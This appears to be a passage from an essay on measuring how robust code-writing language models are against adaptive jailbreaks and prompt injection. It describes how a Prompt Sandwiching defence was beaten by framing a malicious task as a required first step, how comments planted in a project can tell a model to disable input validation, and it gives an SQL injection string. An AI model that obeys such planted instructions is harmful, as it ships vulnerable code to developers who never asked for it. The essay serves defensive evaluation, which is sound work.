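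Three kinds of evidence can support a claim about the worst case. The weakest is testing on a fixed list of prompt variants. Testing with an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack to suit the defence, is stronger, provided the researchers state the attacker's budget. A proof that covers every prompt would be the strongest. Without a proof, testing gives only an upper bound on security, as exploit tests do for a single program.

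Adaptive attackers can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with fixed lists or generic automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues used an automated loop that proposes attacks, scores the model's responses, and uses the best attempts to write new ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The team broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

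One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. A successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request didn't stop this attack, because the agent treated the malicious task as part of that request. Against this defence and a similar one, a fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

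NIST found a similar gap when its staff and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others. The best older attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%.

Newer models are harder to break, but adaptive attacks still find failures that fixed ones miss. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising the requests in fixed ways almost never worked, while an adaptive search got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of them. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents, and all 13 frontier models failed at least once. The closest equivalent for vulnerable code is INSEC, whose automated search found comments that more than tripled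 the rate of vulnerable completions.

A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, warns that 6,000 failed injection attempts do not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. If the attempts were independent and of the same kind, a standard rule of thumb puts the success rate below about 3/6,000, or 0.05%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.05%, another 6,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. The rule does not bound the success rate of a new kind of attack.

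The right size for the attacker's budget is open to dispute. Nasr and colleagues assume plentiful computing power and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for judging whether a defence works in principle, but a company choosing an assistant also needs to know what an attack costs, since higher costs deter some attackers. Those costs may be falling. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants such as Claude Code to read the code of three injection defences and write attacks against them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. The same tools make adaptive tests cheaper for researchers, so cost is becoming a poor reason to rely on a fixed list.

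### Can a model resist every prompt?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They describe a model P as a mixture of a part that behaves badly and a part that behaves well:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part, P₋, before anyone types a prompt. A prompt shifts the weights in the way that evidence shifts the odds between two explanations. The attacker writes sentences typical of the bad part, and each one multiplies its odds by roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. After n sentences the odds of bad behaviour are about

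α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

With α at one in a million and β at 5, three sentences bring the odds to about 3 to 1, and four bring them to nearly 500 to 1. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of a chosen bad level. Because α appears inside a logarithm, training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the attack by only 6.9/β sentences, or about 1.4 in this example. Opening instructions to behave well force the attacker to write more, roughly in proportion to their length, but they don't prevent the attack.

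Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They estimated that about three sentences would change its behaviour, which was close to what they observed. But they tested traits such as agreeableness, and they had to train a separate model to stand in for the bad part.

It is less clear that the theorem applies to code. It assumes that part of the model behaves badly whatever the prompt, but a model that writes injectable queries may handle passwords correctly. Insecure code in the project would be the closest equivalent to sentences typical of the bad part, but GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote secure code in 42% of attempts with such code nearby. The theorem also covers only the model, so it doesn't rule out a system that checks the model's output. Even if a harmful prompt exists in theory, attackers may have no way to get it into the conversation. Schneier makes a similar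 distinction for prompt injection, which he considers impossible to prevent in general but increasingly possible to block in specific cases.

### When the user asks for insecure code

A worst case over all prompts would be a poor criterion even if the theorem were false. A teacher might ask for a login function that is open to SQL injection, so that a class can practise finding the flaw. If this prompt is in the set, a model that writes the function fails, and so does a model that refuses, because it hasn't done the task. Every model would score 0%, so we couldn't use the score to distinguish a careful model from a careless one.

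A threat model solves this by specifying who writes each part of the prompt. Failure then means insecure code that the honest party didn't ask for. The teacher's request doesn't belong in the set because no attacker wrote any of it, but the same sentence would belong if a stranger hid it in someone else's project.

The same test applies to prompts that reverse security advice, such as a comment to disable input validation. Obeying the comment is correct if a developer wrote it for a quick experiment, but it is a security failure if a stranger planted it. A developer may also have written it out of ignorance, like the one who chose a Caesar cipher to protect a secret key. Even without an attacker, the resulting code can hurt people, so the model should at least warn the developer.

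In Tessa and colleagues' audit, the attacker is also the user who receives the insecure code. They justify this by analogy with a provider who guarantees that a model will never produce harmful output. A single insecure program would break that guarantee, even if the user had asked for it. Without that guarantee, the lower security rates under reversed advice mainly show that hardened models still follow instructions. The lower rates show a security failure only if we also assume that someone other than the user wrote the comment.

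The model often can't tell who wrote a comment. A practical criterion could accept a response that would be reasonable whoever the author was, such as keeping the validation and telling the developer about the conflicting comment. Obeying the comment and adding a warning is riskier, since an agent may run the code before anyone reads the warning.

The variants must also leave the task unchanged, and software can't reliably check this by comparing the wording. Wang, Li and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.21 between two spellings of a function name that differ only in capitalization. "Enable input validation" and "disable input validation" have nearly identical wording but opposite meanings. People therefore need to review at least a sample of the variants.

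### What averages are for

A company can't use worst-case scores to estimate how many vulnerable programs its developers will produce by accident. One imaginary assistant writes vulnerable code for 1% of prompts, but every task has some wording that makes it do so, so its worst-case score is 0%. Another always writes vulnerable code for the same 10% of tasks and never for the rest, so its worst-case score is 90%. Over a million ordinary requests, the first would write about 10,000 vulnerable programs and the second about 100,000. Honest developers would be better off with the first, unless attackers can influence their prompts.

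An average supports this kind of estimate only if the test prompts resemble those that developers write. A benchmark of unusually hard vulnerabilities can be useful for comparing models, but its average doesn't support such an estimate.

Small tests can also miss rare failures that matter at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict them. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that an output shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be well below 1%, so a single output would usually reveal nothing. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

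log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ, and a and b are the fitted constants. Extending the line to a larger n predicts the riskiest prompt among that many. With p₁ to pₙ as the probabilities for n prompts, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Unlike the formula for repeated attempts, this method allows each prompt to have a different probability. In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to warn of a problem early but not to estimate its cost.

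The misuse tests involved instructions for making dangerous substances, so the method may not be as accurate for vulnerable code. The method also requires future prompts to come from the same source as the test prompts. That is reasonable for ordinary users who get vulnerable code by accident, but an attacker who adapts will use prompts outside the tested range.

### Checking the code instead of the prompt

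A provider can also inspect every finished program and deliver only those that pass. If the check rejects every program with a certain flaw, no prompt can make the service deliver one. An attacker could still make the model write programs that fail the check, and the developer would then get nothing. Such a service could be secure in the worst case but have a worst-case secure-and-functional score of 0%.

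Exploit tests and scanners don't provide this guarantee, because they miss some flaws, so the security of the delivered code still depends on the prompt. An attacker who knows which scanner the provider uses can aim for the flaws it misses, so the miss rate could be much higher under attack than on ordinary code.

Formal verification is stronger because it proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For the mailing list, the specification might require the function to delete every row whose address equals the visitor's text and no others. Version A fails this specification because it pastes the text into the command, so the input `' OR '1'='1` deletes every row. Version B can meet it if the database library treats the text as data, as documented.

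Version B still lets anyone unsubscribe anyone else because the specification doesn't say who may remove an address, so the website would have a security flaw even with a correct proof. Frontier agents do especially badly on such unwritten rules, as their near-total failure on information exposure showed.

Some requirements have nothing to do with what a program returns. *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair* (2026) includes a comment by Hamed Okhravi that code may have to meet time limits, save power or resist side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a program's running time. For example, a function may compare a password with the correct one letter by letter and stop at the first difference. A proof that covers only the function's answers would miss the flaw, because the answers are always right. But the function takes slightly longer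 when more of the first letters are right, so an attacker can guess the password one letter at a time.

The source of the specification also matters. If a model derives it from the prompt, an instruction to disable validation, planted in a comment, could weaken both the program and the standard for judging it. People can avoid this by setting some rules in advance for every task, for instance that text from a visitor must never become part of a database command.

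### The audit's advice on reporting

Tessa and colleagues end their audit with seven principles for research on secure code generation. The three most useful are to state a threat model, to test security and functionality on the same outputs, and to report refusals, broken programs and missing answers separately. The evidence on SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec supports all three, since most of their failures did not show up in a single security rate.

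A method's access to a model doesn't determine an attacker's access, so their advice on threat models needs correcting. They say that methods with access to a model's weights, such as SVEN, should consider attacks during training, while methods that work only through prompts should consider attacks through prompts. But anyone who can type a prompt can attack SVEN that way, and the audit included such attacks.

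The audit also recommends testing with adaptive prompts, although its own attacks were a fixed set that GPT-4o wrote without seeing how the hardened models responded. Its recommended attacks include harmless rephrasing, jailbreaks and reversed advice. Researchers should report results for each type separately, because reversing the advice in a request may change the correct answer, while rephrasing the request does not.

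Counting a program as secure only if every analyser and test passes it is too strict for routine use. If four checkers each wrongly reject 10% of good programs, independently, the rule rejects 34% of good programs. A perfect model's worst-case score, which requires the programs for all ten variants of a prompt to pass, would then be about 1.5%. Tessa and colleagues' position paper allows weighted voting as an alternative and keeps the strict rule for high-stakes uses. Basing the score on functional tests and exploits would be better still, with people reviewing a sample of the programs on which the other checkers disagree.

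The audit rightly recommends comparing language-model judges with human verdicts. Tessa and colleagues checked some of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand but don't report how often they agreed with them. Their last principle, to use formal methods and teach models why code is secure, is a research direction and doesn't help anyone report results today.

None of the seven principles asks for the comparison missing from the audit itself, the same attacks on the model without hardening.

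### A reporting template

Some developers already publish part of the necessary information for prompt injection. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 covers four settings, including coding, and gives results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 in one setting, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. A report on secure code generation should include at least the items in the table below, where the numbers in the last column are invented.

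| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, agent, security instructions and output checks, with an unhardened version for comparison | One agent, with and without a security reminder |
| Threat model | Who writes each part of the prompt, what they can see and what counts as success | A stranger edits comments in one file, sees the finished code and succeeds if it works but has a chosen flaw |
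| Tasks and variants | Source of the tasks, number of variants and how people checked that the task stayed the same | 100 tasks from real projects, 10 comments for each, two reviewers |
| Average | Secure-and-functional rate on unaltered prompts and on variants, with margins of error | 70% unaltered, 64% on variants, each ±8 points |
| Worst-case score | Share of tasks with success on every variant, and on as many repeats of the unaltered prompt | 38% over 10 variants, 55% over 10 repeats |
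| Adaptive attack | What the attacker practised on, the cost, and the share of tasks broken after different numbers of attempts | Practised on 40 other tasks for $500, broke 3% after 1 attempt, 12% after 10 and 21% after 100 |
| Failures | Vulnerable, broken, refused and missing outputs | On variants: 19% vulnerable, 12% broken, 4% refused, 1% missing |
| Checkers | Tests, exploits and scanners, their error rates in a manual review, and what they don't cover | Reviewers found flaws in 8 of 100 programs that had passed, nobody tested for timing leaks |
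| Legitimate security work | Share of legitimate requests that the system refused | 5% of 200 requests |
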